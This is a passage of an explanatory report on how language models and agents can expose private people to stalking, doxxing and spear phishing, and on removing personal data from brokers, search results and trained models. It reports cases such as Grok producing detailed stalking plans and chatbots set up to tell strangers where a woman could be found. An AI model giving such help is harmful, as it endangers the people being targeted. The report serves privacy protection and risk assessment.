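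Several stalkers have since used chatbots, though prosecutors have not said that a chatbot located their victims. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes a man who relied on a chatbot's advice while he harassed 11 women in several states, turned up at their homes and workplaces, and posted their names and locations online. One of the women had to move, according to the indictment described in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*.

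A Florida man told ChatGPT where his former girlfriend often went and that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation (凤凰网, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). The police received only his side of the conversation, so their file does not show whether ChatGPT told him anything he didn't already know.

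The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that chatbots rarely help to locate victims. A CNN report carried by KRDO describes how investigators now often use chat histories as evidence, so some of these searches should come to light. But prosecutors can prove stalking without showing how the defendant found the victim's address, and a model running on someone's own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

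### Being harassed after exposure

*Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes the prosecution of a man who targeted more than a dozen women he knew. He posted fake sexual images of them with their names and home addresses. He also programmed at least three chatbots with one woman's name, image and personal information. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her.

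The chatbots published details about her that the man already had, and they could keep answering strangers while he slept. When he was sentenced in July 2025, many of his victims were still receiving threats from people who had seen his posts. An assessor who finds a doxxing post should therefore search for copies and for chatbots that use the person's name.

People have also built AI tools for doxxing. *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, 2026) reports research by the group Open Measures into an anonymous forum where members coordinate harassment. Members had discussed at least three such tools since October 2025. The tools' developers had connected existing language models to search tools and databases of leaked records. The creator of one tool claimed that it could compile a full dossier from a single request.

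Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals. This is the best evidence that people already use language models to profile private individuals for harassment, but it does not show how accurate the reports were or what happened to their subjects afterwards.

In other cases, the offender used AI for a different part of the harassment. According to an FBI affidavit described in Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, a man "swatted" a couple he knew by making a false emergency call to send armed police to their home. The FBI obtained prompts he had used to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled one of his victims. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT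 to harass and humiliate her. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May.

### Being deceived with personal details

Phishing uses fake messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over passwords or money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. A fraudster with Marta's profile could pose as the school's chess club and ask her to confirm her son's place for Wednesday.

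Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well automated spear phishing emails work. Their tool gathered information about each target, built a profile of their weak points, and wrote and sent an email. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

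| Type of email | Clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a person's help | 56% |

If the groups were about equal, each had around 25 people, so the arbitrary emails fooled about three people and the automated ones 13 or 14. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. The tie between the tool and the human experts is much less certain, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

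The experiment also can't show how much the profile contributed. The arbitrary emails may have been less personal, less relevant and less well written than the automated ones, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Clicking is only the first step in a fraud, and someone who opens a link may still notice something wrong before typing a password.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to judge phishing emails. One group judged emails that a model had written from public social media posts, and another judged emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. People found the model's emails slightly more realistic and not very suspicious. These opinions don't show how many people would click, because people who know they are judging emails may be more careful than they would be with a full inbox.

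Criminals already use chatbots for fraud. CyberScoop describes an OpenAI report that covered three romance scams, including one in Cambodia in which people and AI both wrote to the victims. The operators used ChatGPT to automate separate tasks. This shows that models help fraudsters hold conversations, but not that the fraudsters first used them to build profiles of the victims.

### Being mistaken for someone else

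Chatbots' mistakes already affect real people, including the Spanish engineer who received a pharmacy's calls and the German doctor wrongly linked to a crime. Brokers make the same kind of mistake, as Docusearch's first answer showed. Members of the harassment forum warned one another that the AI tools could mix people up or invent details.

Swatting makes a wrong address especially dangerous, because the caller never has to go to the house and see who lives there. None of the prosecutions above involved a model's mistake that led to an attack on the wrong person, so this harm is possible but not documented.

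### How much a model adds

Sceptics can argue that language models add little to these risks, because the facts were already for sale. The New Hampshire stalker needed only a credit card, and many people-search sites charge a small fee or nothing. Several stalkers in recent cases knew their victims personally and had no need to look them up. Personalized phishing is not new either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2018 tool by Seymour and Tully that used older machine learning to write messages based on people's social media posts. The tool achieved click rates of 30% to 66% in one experiment. Heiding and colleagues' automated emails did no better than those written by human experts.

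The reply is that models reduce the cost, skill and time that an offender needs, as Chen and colleagues showed with an agent that builds a profile for under $3. An invented example shows why cost matters to a fraudster. Suppose that one in 200 recipients of a personalized email loses $1,000. Each email then brings in $5 on average:

$1,000 × 1/200 = $5

If a scam email earns $5 on average, a fraudster who pays someone $20 an hour to spend half an hour researching and writing each one loses $5 per email. If an agent does the same work for $1, the fraudster makes $4 per email and can send thousands. The number of victims rises even though each email is no more convincing than before.

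Each argument holds for a different kind of offender. The New Hampshire stalker paid $204 and waited almost six weeks for a work address, so an easier search would probably not have changed whether he went ahead, though it might have given him the address sooner. The money and time a search takes matter far more to a fraudster with thousands of possible targets, or to a forum member who would lose interest after an hour of searching.

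A model is most useful to a stalker with only one target when the victim has moved or changed their name. The old address is then useless, and finding the new one may require patiently linking small clues, which agents do well. Some chatbots also give advice after the search. *Privacy concerns raised* (Cluley, 2025) reports that in Futurism's follow-up to its address test, Grok produced detailed stalking plans, while four rival chatbots declined to help.

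A chatbot company can also reduce the risk by reading a user's threats and reporting them, as OpenAI could with the Florida man. A broker may not do the same; Docusearch telephoned the New Hampshire man at least once and kept selling to him. Reporting works only if the user reveals the plan and the company notices, and it doesn't protect against a stalker who runs a model privately.

### Comparing the same search with and without a model

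Chen and colleagues compared an agent with doctoral students, but an offender would use both a model and their own judgement. An assessor therefore needs to know how much better people do with a model than without one. A fair test could work like this:

1. Recruit volunteers who agree to be searched for, and record each person's true home address, workplace and weekly routine.
2. Recruit searchers without special training. For each volunteer, randomly choose one searcher to use a model and another to work without one.
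3. Give both the same starting facts, budget and time limit. Both should be able to use ordinary search engines and people-search sites, because a real offender could.
4. Record the correct facts, the wrong people named, and the minutes and money spent. Show each profile only to its subject, then delete it.

Suppose the searchers find the current home addresses of 12 out of 40 volunteers without a model and 18 with one. They find ten of the addresses both ways, eight only with the model and two only without it. If the model made no difference, each of the last ten addresses would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of at least eight of them favouring the model would be:

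(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

This is suggestive, but a cautious assessor would want more volunteers. The ten addresses found both with and without a model are also useful for comparing search times. If they took 34 minutes without a model and six with one, the model saves time even if it finds no additional addresses.

The result may depend on who searches. A professional investigator might only work faster, while a beginner might find addresses they would otherwise have missed. Repeating the test with investigators would show how much skill the model replaces.

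For phishing, the same model should write one set of emails with the volunteers' profiles and another without them. The difference in clicks would measure the effect of the personal details, which Heiding and colleagues could not measure with their control group. Adding emails that people wrote from the same profiles would show whether the model writes better emails than people do or only writes them faster. The volunteers would have to agree beforehand to receive test emails, without knowing when they would arrive.

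### Who is most exposed

A search that finds someone's new address is most dangerous for survivors of domestic abuse. A survivor's former partner may also know her nicknames, relatives, hobbies, medical needs and way of writing, and can recognise her in a post that would mean nothing to a stranger. Tests that start with only a name and an employer therefore understate her exposure. With her consent, an assessor should give the agent the facts that the former partner knows, using a model that runs offline wherever possible. The assessor should also check her relatives' pages and her children's schools.

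Judges and other officials attract anger from people they have never met. EPIC lists the murder of a Maryland judge outside his home in October 2023 and the attack on the husband of the Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the couple's home in October 2022, but the list doesn't show how each attacker found the house. Although officials do public work, their home addresses and children are private. The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, named after a judge's son whom a gunman killed at the family home in 2020, is a federal law that protects judges' personal information, but most people who face threats have no comparable law.

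Many sex workers use a working name so that clients, relatives and landlords can't connect the work with their legal identity. A single reused photograph, phone number or phrase can link the two. An assessor should start one search from the working name and another from the legal name, and check whether both lead to the same person. After even one link, the person may lose their home or custody of a child as well as their safety.

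Some ordinary jobs also create a risk. Several of the women in the Pennsylvania case worked at gyms, where anyone can walk in and a published class timetable may show who is on duty. Marta's staff page gives similar information about her at the clinic, so removing her home address would not protect her from someone who waits outside at five o'clock.

### Legitimate searches

The same tools can help people with good reasons to search. A journalist may need to confirm that a witness is real, or find out who runs a fraudulent charity. Someone who grew up in care may want to find a brother or sister. A tenant about to pay a deposit may want to know whether the supposed landlord owns the flat. An abuse survivor may need to know whether her former partner has moved nearby. The main option for many of these people used to be a professional investigator, which few could afford, so cheap searches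 benefit them.

Most of these tasks need much less than a full profile. The tenant needs to know whose name is on the deed, not where the owner's children go to school. A tool can help trace a relative by passing on a message, which lets the relative decide whether to reply. Journalism is harder to limit in advance because a reporter may not know which details matter, but the reporter can still leave a private person's address out of the article. In Indicator's *Briefing*, an interviewee who works with such research tools recommends knowing the legal basis for a search and practising data minimization (collecting no more than the task requires).

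An assessor can test whether a product stays within this limit by asking it the tenant's question about a consenting volunteer's property. A good answer would confirm only who owns the flat. If the product refuses to answer, a tenant may lose a deposit to a fraudster. A product that adds the owner's phone number and relatives has disclosed far more than the tenant needed.

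## Removing personal data from brokers, search results and websites

No single request covers every page that an agent might read, so someone who wants to remove the data behind a profile has to make separate requests to publishers, data brokers and search engines, and the order matters.

### The order of work

1. Find the exposed pages. The person or a helper runs ordinary web searches, including for nicknames and old phone numbers, and repeats the chatbot and agent tests. They list each page, the facts on it and whoever controls it. Anyone facing threats should save dated copies first, because the police may need them after a page has gone.
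2. Remove what the person controls, such as forgotten accounts and the nickname that links a café review to a running club.
3. Ask relatives, employers, clubs and other publishers to take down or shorten their pages.
4. Ask data brokers to delete their files, starting with any people-search site that shows a current address.
5. Ask search engines to drop results for pages that remain and to refresh results for pages that have changed.
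6. Check again with the same searches and tests.

Removal requests go to publishers before brokers because a people-search site that deletes Marta Lind's record can scrape her workplace again if the clinic's staff page still names her. In an emergency, such as when a stalker is already looking for someone, the search results and people-search pages that show the person's address should be removed first.

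Each kind of removal leaves something behind:

| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a post or account | The original | Screenshots, quotations, archived copies, relatives' posts |
| Editing a publisher's page | The fact on that page | Older versions in web archives, copies on other sites |
| Deleting a broker's file | That broker's record and listing | Records it has already sold, other brokers' files, the public record it came from |
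| Delisting a search result | The link in one search engine | The page itself, and links in other search engines |

None of these changes a model that has already trained on the page.

Public records are the hardest to remove. Counties that publish property deeds rarely take one down for an ordinary buyer, and each broker that copies the deeds picks up the address again. Many US states run confidentiality programmes that give abuse survivors a substitute address for official records. These programmes usually don't erase older records, so they help most when a survivor enrols before moving.

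A removal request can also give a company new information. A person can limit this by using a separate email address and supplying only details that the company already shows, but some companies ask for more. The Office of Governor Newsom's *ICYMI* (2026) describes a California case against LocateSmarter, a broker that demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of the sale of their data.

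### What a website publisher can do

Marta's clinic could replace her name and hours with "Reception" and the clinic's opening times, since few visitors need to know when a particular receptionist works. The school could thank the chess club's helpers in a printed newsletter instead of online. Some names have to stay, for instance where patients need to check a doctor's registration.

Removing a link to an old newsletter leaves the PDF itself online, where a search engine may still find it. The publisher should delete the file, have the server report that it no longer exists, and ask search engines to crawl its address again. If the publisher also blocks crawlers through robots.txt, the old result may linger because they can't detect that the file is gone. Blocking crawlers can also stop a "noindex" tag from working. The tag tells search engines to leave a page out of their results, but they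 have to read the page to see it.

The publisher should then search its own site for the person's name, since the same text often appears in event listings and feeds. It can also ask the Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages, to exclude the page. Setting expiry dates on staff rotas and newsletters would prevent many removal requests.

### Opting out by hand or paying a service

Most people-search sites have an opt-out form, but it can be hard to find. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), reporters found 35 brokers that had coded their deletion pages to stay out of Google's results.

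In *Data Defense* (2024), the US consumer group Consumer Reports tested manual opt-outs and seven paid removal services. It tracked the listings of 32 volunteers on 13 people-search sites. Some volunteers had their opt-outs done by hand, and each of the others had one of the paid services.

| Method | Listings removed | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opting out by hand | 70% | One week |
| Optery | 68% | Four months |
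| EasyOptOuts | 65% | Four months |
| All seven services together | 35% (117 of 332) | Four months |
| Confidently | 6% | Four months |
| ReputationDefender | 6% | Four months |

The 32 volunteers were spread over eight methods, an average of only four each, so the gap between 65% and 70% means very little, though the gap between 68% and 6% is too large to dismiss. Price was a poor guide to quality, since EasyOptOuts cost only about $20 a year. No service cleared its volunteers from all 13 sites.

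Participants in a larger study, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), subscribed to four popular services and checked the records each one found. The services removed 48.2% of the records they identified, but participants recognised only 41.1% of those records as their own. A service's count of "records removed" may therefore include many about strangers with similar names. A service that contacts hundreds of brokers may also give a customer's details to some that had no record of her.

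Both studies are older than California's deletion platform, and the services may have improved since. The evidence still favours opting out by hand from the few sites that show a current address, then paying a cheap service to handle the rest if time is short. The customer should open the pages herself instead of relying on the service's progress report.

### Fifty listings, and why one may be enough

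Removed listings come back because brokers keep buying data. Deletion can make this more likely, because a broker that erases everything about a person cannot recognise their details in the next batch unless it keeps a suppression list, a minimal record of people whose data it must not sell.

Suppose Marta has 50 listings. She gets 70% of them removed, and a fifth of those later return:

50 × 0.70 = 35 removed

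35 × 0.20 = 7 returned

50 − 35 + 7 = 22 remaining

A check made a week after the requests would have found 15, so she needs to look again after a month, after four months and then every few months. She should also record whether each listing she finds was never removed or was removed and later reappeared, because the two cases require different requests.

A second round of requests might cut the 22 remaining listings to about 10, if each again had a 70% chance of removal. But the 15 that survived the first round may be on sites that ignore all removal requests. In that case, the second round would remove only the seven that had returned, and one or two of those would come back, leaving about 16. Repeating the request won't help with sites that ignore it, but a complaint to a regulator might.

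An agent doesn't need many listings. If it has a 10% chance of opening any particular one, and the chances are independent, its chance of finding at least one of them is:

with 50 listings: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

with 22 listings: 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

Marta has removed more than half of her listings but barely changed the chance that an agent finds her address. It may not even fall to 90%, because a listing that used to be on the fifth page of results may move to the first when the others disappear. A remaining page can also name a relative whose own listing gives the same address.

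Partial removal still has some value. A person who gives up after two dead links may never reach the page that is still up, and an agent that finds only one old address and one new one has less evidence for which is current. But whether each dangerous fact can still be found anywhere is a better measure than the number of listings. Marta's home address may be on 40 sites, while only the school's newsletter reveals where she is on Wednesday afternoons. One email to the school could remove that fact completely, while her address might still be online after 20 successful broker requests.

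### California's single request

California's Delete Act of 2023 created something close to a single request to every broker. The regulator CalPrivacy opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process its requests since 1 August. It is free and works like this:

1. The person proves that they live in California through a separate state system. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that DROP stores only the result of this check.
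2. They enter their name, birth date, postcode, email address and phone number. They can add identifiers for their phone's advertising profile, television or car.
3. DROP hashes each entry, turning it into a scrambled code. The same entry always produces the same code, while a single different letter produces a completely different one.
4. Brokers download lists of these codes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches.
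5. A broker that finds a match must delete what it holds, including inferences, unless an exemption applies. It must tell its contractors to do the same, then report the result.
6. The broker keeps a suppression list and screens newly collected data against it before selling any.

CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* lists six kinds of code that brokers can match. One combines first name, last name, birth date and postcode, so a broker that has only Marta's old postcode, or no birth date, won't match her using that code. Her phone number or email address might still match. By mid-July, users had supplied about 1.3 million identifiers in 345,000 requests, or fewer than four per request (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026, *DROP Update*). Anyone who has moved or changed their name should add former details wherever the form allows it.

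Hashing gives these details limited protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a dishonest broker could hash them all and work out which ones people had submitted. The rules forbid brokers from using the lists for any other purpose.

The user can follow each broker's answer on the platform. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) defines the possible results:

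| Status | What happened | What the broker may still hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted | It found a match | Facts that the law exempts |
| Opted out of sale | Several people shared the identifier, such as a family phone number | The whole file, which it can no longer sell or share |
| Exempted | It found a match but may lawfully keep the data | The exempt data |
| Not found | It found no match | Nothing, or a file under other details |
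| Pending | It has not processed the request | Everything |

The biggest exemption is for publicly available information. The law firm Manatt notes in *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* that DROP does not cover it. Information that a person gave the company directly is also exempt. If Marta lived in California, a people-search site could therefore report "deleted" and still hold the address it had copied from her property deed, and she could find out only by looking at the site.

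### From 45 days to 30

Brokers must currently collect new deletion requests at least every 45 days and then have up to 45 days to process them, so someone who submits a request just after a broker collects them may wait 90 days. The governor signed AB 883, which shortens this wait, on 27 September, but it had not taken effect by early December 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 883* replaces both periods with 30 days, which cuts the longest wait to about 60. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms the change.

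Brokers should have to meet the 30-day limit from 1 January 2027, because AB 883 passed as an ordinary majority bill without an urgency clause, and such laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. The date is easy to misread because the amended law still contains the old version's starting date, "Beginning August 1, 2026".

A shorter cycle also limits how long a broker can hold data it has bought again. The law already bans brokers from selling new data about someone who has asked for deletion, whatever the cycle's length.

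### How well the platform is working

More than 242,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by late February, White reports in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. The total had passed 600,000 by 24 November, according to a CalPrivacy announcement that Tobin (2026) examines in *The Fine Print*. That is still under 2% of the state's internet users, who number roughly 35 million according to a CalPrivacy board member in PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*.

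CalPrivacy counted more than 650 registered brokers in October. It said that 99% of users had had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. By late November the average user had received over 200 deletions, which is equivalent to a little under a third of the registered brokers. The rest have not necessarily broken the law, because many brokers hold no data about a given person.

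Tobin points out that these figures come from the brokers' own reports, and nobody has published the share of brokers that comply fully. Starting in 2028, brokers will have to undergo independent audits every three years. CalPrivacy proposed rules for these audits in November (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*). Until the audits begin, researchers could test the platform much as Consumer Reports tested the paid services, by recording volunteers' listings before they sign up and looking for them again after 90 days.

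The penalties for ignoring requests are severe on paper. A broker can owe $200 per person per day, so ignoring 1,000 people for 30 days could cost it:

1,000 × 30 × $200 = $6 million

Actual fines have been much smaller. Manatt reports fines of $34,400 to $62,600 for brokers that failed to register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) reports that one company, Background Alert, agreed to shut down until the end of 2028. The latest case in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* is from 27 August, before the first 45-day cycle had ended, so those cases can't show how the regulator will treat brokers that fail to delete personal data. The industry has asked for limited enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

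From July 2027, AB 883 will let California's attorney general and local government lawyers sue brokers on behalf of judges and elected officials, with punitive damages for wilful violations. It gives private individuals no equivalent. From January 2027, a separate law, SB 923, will help everyone in the state by requiring ordinary businesses, such as shops, to delete data they obtained from others as well as data they collected themselves, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

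### Erasure and delisting in Europe

European law covers more kinds of data, but people have to send more requests. Under the GDPR, a person can ask any organisation to erase personal data that it no longer needs or has no lawful reason to hold. The organisation normally has a month to answer, with up to two more for complicated requests. The law has no general exemption for public information, so a broker can't refuse merely because it found an address in a public register. An organisation can refuse where freedom of expression or a legal duty requires it to keep the data, which often protects news archives and the registers themselves.

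Under the GDPR, people can also ask an organisation where it obtained their data and who received it. An organisation that erases data must usually tell those recipients, so one request can lead to several deletions. But Europe has no equivalent of DROP, and people still have to identify each company.

In *Google Spain* (2014), a search for a man's name brought up old newspaper notices about his debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove results for a person's name if they are inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. The person's rights generally prevail over the public's interest in finding the page unless the person plays a role in public life, so the rule is particularly useful to private individuals.

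Delisting removes a page from search results for a person's name, but the page stays online. It therefore protects less against an agent than against a neighbour who searches only the name. For example, an agent that searches for a clinic and "receptionist" could still find the receptionist's staff page. Searchers outside Europe may also still see delisted results, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2019 that EU law does not require Google to delist results worldwide. An assessor should test delisting with several search engines and with queries that leave out the name.

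### Places with neither right

Most Americans have no equivalent of DROP or of the European delisting right. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes that people outside California must write to brokers one at a time, though public registries in Vermont, Texas and Oregon show which companies to contact. Some states give people a right to deletion, and CalPrivacy names Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey as states where that right already covers data a business obtained from someone else.

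Where no such law applies, people depend on companies' own policies. Many people-search sites accept opt-outs from anyone. Since 2022, Google has also considered requests to remove results that show a person's home address, phone number or email address, although it may keep results from government or news sites. Copyright can help with photographs, because people usually own the copyright in selfies they took and can demand that a website remove copies. It doesn't protect facts such as addresses.

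## Removing a person's data from a trained model

If a model memorized Marta Lind's address before she got it off the web, the address is still in the model's weights. The developer can respond in five ways, each of which leaves something behind:

| Method | What the developer does | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Trains a new model without her data | Copies of the old model |
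| Differentially private training | Limits from the start how much any one record can affect the model | Facts that appear in many records |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the finished model to make the fact unlikely | Traces that further training can bring back |
| Overwriting | Trains the finished model on a false fact | A falsehood that the model now states |
| Output blocking | Stops the fact from appearing in answers | The fact in the weights, and a copy in the filter |

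### Training without the data

Retraining the model without Marta's data removes it most completely, because a model that was never trained on her address can't have memorized it. But *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) notes that retraining is far too expensive to repeat for every request. A developer already preparing a new model could leave out the pages about her at little extra cost, if it can find them all, including those that use only her nickname.

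Even if a developer perfectly retrains an open model without a person's data, nobody can recall the copies of the old model that people have already downloaded. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that retraining can even make the removed text easier to extract, because someone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

Differentially private training is a precaution that a developer takes before anyone makes a request. It ensures that adding or removing one record would barely change which model comes out of training. Formally, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible models:

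P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the trained model. δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that break this limit. To meet the definition, the training program caps how far each record can move the weights, then adds random noise.

The protection depends on what counts as a record. Suppose that a record is one web page, ε is 0.1 and δ is small enough to ignore. If one page shows Marta's address, its presence can make any outcome, such as a model that reveals the address, at most 1.11 times as likely:

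e^0.1 ≈ 1.11

If 40 people-search sites show it, the limits multiply, and the guarantee allows the outcome to become 55 times as likely:

e^(40 × 0.1) = e^4 ≈ 55

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. The model's developers detected no memorization, but it was less capable than models trained normally. Ha and colleagues doubt that the makers of mainstream models will accept that loss soon. The method also can't help someone whose address is already in a trained model.

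### The unlearning objective

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The developer draws up a forget set *F*, such as questions about Marta's phone number with the true answers, and a keep set *K* of material that the model should still handle well. A program then adjusts the weights, θ, to make this total as small as possible:

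average over *K* of [−log p_θ(*y*|*x*)] − λ × average over *F* of [−log p_θ(*y*|*x*)]

Here p_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. The expression in square brackets is the loss, which is low when the listed answer has a high probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives Marta's number with a probability of 0.9, and rises to 13.8 if that probability falls to one in a million.

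The first term keeps the loss low on the keep set, so the model doesn't lose its other knowledge. The second has a minus sign, so the program can reduce the total by raising the loss on the forget set. The number λ sets the weight of forgetting relative to keeping.

The second term has no bound, because the loss on the true number keeps growing as that number's probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep improving the total long after the number has become hard to extract, and each further step may damage weights that also store other facts. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a later method, reduces this risk by making smaller updates once the number has become unlikely.

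### From invented authors to real email addresses

TOFU, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, became a standard test of unlearning. Researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, make it unlearn some of those authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on them. Using invented authors made this comparison possible without exposing real people. However, passing the test shows only that a model no longer answers certain questions.

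In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal data. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. They then tried to remove people's contact details from the model. For comparison, they trained another model on the news alone. The table shows some results when the developer had a list of only a fifth of the contact details. The figures in the recovery column are deliberately approximate.

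| Model | Details given when asked directly | Details recovered after further training | Score on news questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.5% | About three-fifths | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | About one in eight | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent (raises the forget loss) | 0.5% | Over half | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | Over half | 23.8 |
| DPO (steers the model to another reply) | 0% | About two-thirds | 10.0 |
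| RMU (changes the model's inner layers) | 0% | Under a fifth | 8.4 |
| Random false answers, worst version | 40.7% | About two-thirds | 32.3 |

The model that never saw the emails still produced about one in eight of the details after further training. It can't have remembered them, so it probably guessed them from the standard format of company email addresses. A removal should therefore aim for that model's score, not for zero. One way to measure progress is:

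share removed = (before − after) / (before − never trained)

By this measure, gradient ascent removed 97% of the leakage in answers to direct questions but only about 13% of what further training could recover. RMU removed about 89% of what further training could recover, but the model's score on the news questions fell by more than two-thirds.

*PrivUn* found that most methods mainly changed the model's final layers, which shape the answer, and left earlier layers mostly unchanged. The form of the keep term also affected the results. When it held the model close to its original output, the model still leaked 12% of the details after gradient ascent, probably because the original output included them.

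Marta's risk depends on what access someone has to the model. A stranger using an ordinary chatbot can't train it further, so the low figures for direct questions are relevant. However, DPO and some other methods also failed when the researchers used more elaborate prompts. Anyone can retrain an open model, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones. The experiment used a small model that had learned the details in fine-tuning, so the percentages may not apply to an address that a large model memorized in pretraining.

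Unlearned facts can also return without any further training. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, use the term "under-forgetting" for cases where the model fails the original question but answers a paraphrase or an indirect version. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a removal can seem to succeed in one language and fail in another, though its tests mainly cover one method and invented facts. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) tested seven common measures of forgetting on three families of models and found that the measures often overstated success because the models kept closely related knowledge.

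### What else the model loses

Peleg and colleagues call the opposite failure over-forgetting. A model that has unlearned Marta's address might also forget the street, the town or other people called Lind. Testers find this harder to check, because the model should retain everything except the target.

Ha and colleagues measured the damage on standard tests of reasoning. When they pushed each method until it stopped all the leaks, gradient ascent cut Llama 3.2's score for physical common sense from 71% to 32%, and NPO cut its score on easy science questions from 79% to 29%. Some of the damaged models got perfect safety scores because they produced only gibberish, which the test counted as harmless.

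These results make unlearning look worse than it has to be, because Ha and colleagues left out the keep set to match their own method, which doesn't need one. *PrivUn* used gentler settings to preserve the model's abilities, and gradient ascent then did little harm but left most of the details recoverable. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that most methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another.

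### Overwriting a fact with a false one

Ha and colleagues' own method, Whiteout, trains the model to link the person to a false fact instead of making it forget the true one. It works in three steps:

1. Software picks a false value. For a home address, it combines a common house number and street name with a real city, then uses a postal checker to confirm that the address does not exist.
2. The model itself writes about ten varied sentences that state the false value as true.
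3. The developer fine-tunes the model on those sentences in the normal way.

The team tested Whiteout on birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, using six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model ten questions about each fact, repeating each question ten times. Whiteout stopped every leak, including when the questions described the person without naming them. Scores for reasoning and safety barely changed, even after 500 removals from one model. On GPT-4o-mini, making and testing one removal cost about $0.14.

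More deeply embedded facts needed more sentences. Ten sentences were enough for a fact that Llama 3.2 had learned from up to 1,000 training samples, but a fact learned from 10,000 samples needed 100. Ha and colleagues tried ten kinds of attack on the protected models, including further training, and recovered nothing.

These results are much better than any in *PrivUn*, but they provide less evidence about private individuals than they seem to. The tests covered 21 public figures and 29 invented people. When the models gave inconsistent or nonsensical email and home addresses, the team implanted false ones by fine-tuning and then removed those. Whiteout's success with home addresses was therefore largely in removing recently implanted facts. On GPT-4o-mini, the team tested only four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings. Finding no leaks in 100 answers about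 a fact is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%.

*PrivUn* also tried training a model on false answers, and some versions made it leak more than before. Whiteout differs by repeating a single false value in many wordings, which may explain its success. Testing both methods on the same data would show whether it does.

### Whiteout's assumptions

Whiteout assumes that a regulator has checked the person's identity and that the developer receives the true fact. This is risky for someone in hiding, because it creates new copies of the address she is trying to protect. But the method may not need the true fact, since the fine-tuning sentences contain only the false value. The developer uses the true value mainly to make sure the two differ and to test the result. A random birth date would almost never match the real one, and the person could check the model's answers herself. *Less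 is More* (2026) describes an unlearning method that is also meant to work with less of the original data.

Ha and colleagues also assume that the true fact is already gone from the web and from public records. This is unrealistic for Marta, because the county still publishes her property deed. A chatbot with web search could find the deed and give her real address, even if the address had been removed from the model's weights. The developer's next model could also learn the address again from a new crawl, so the developer would have to repeat the removal or keep pages about her out of the training data.

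Finally, the protected model gives false information. A made-up address could waste a process server's time or, worse, mislead someone trying to send help. The postal check only partly protects strangers. More than 80% of the protected models' answers matched the chosen false value, but the rest were other plausible values that the postal checker had not screened, and some of those could be real people's homes.

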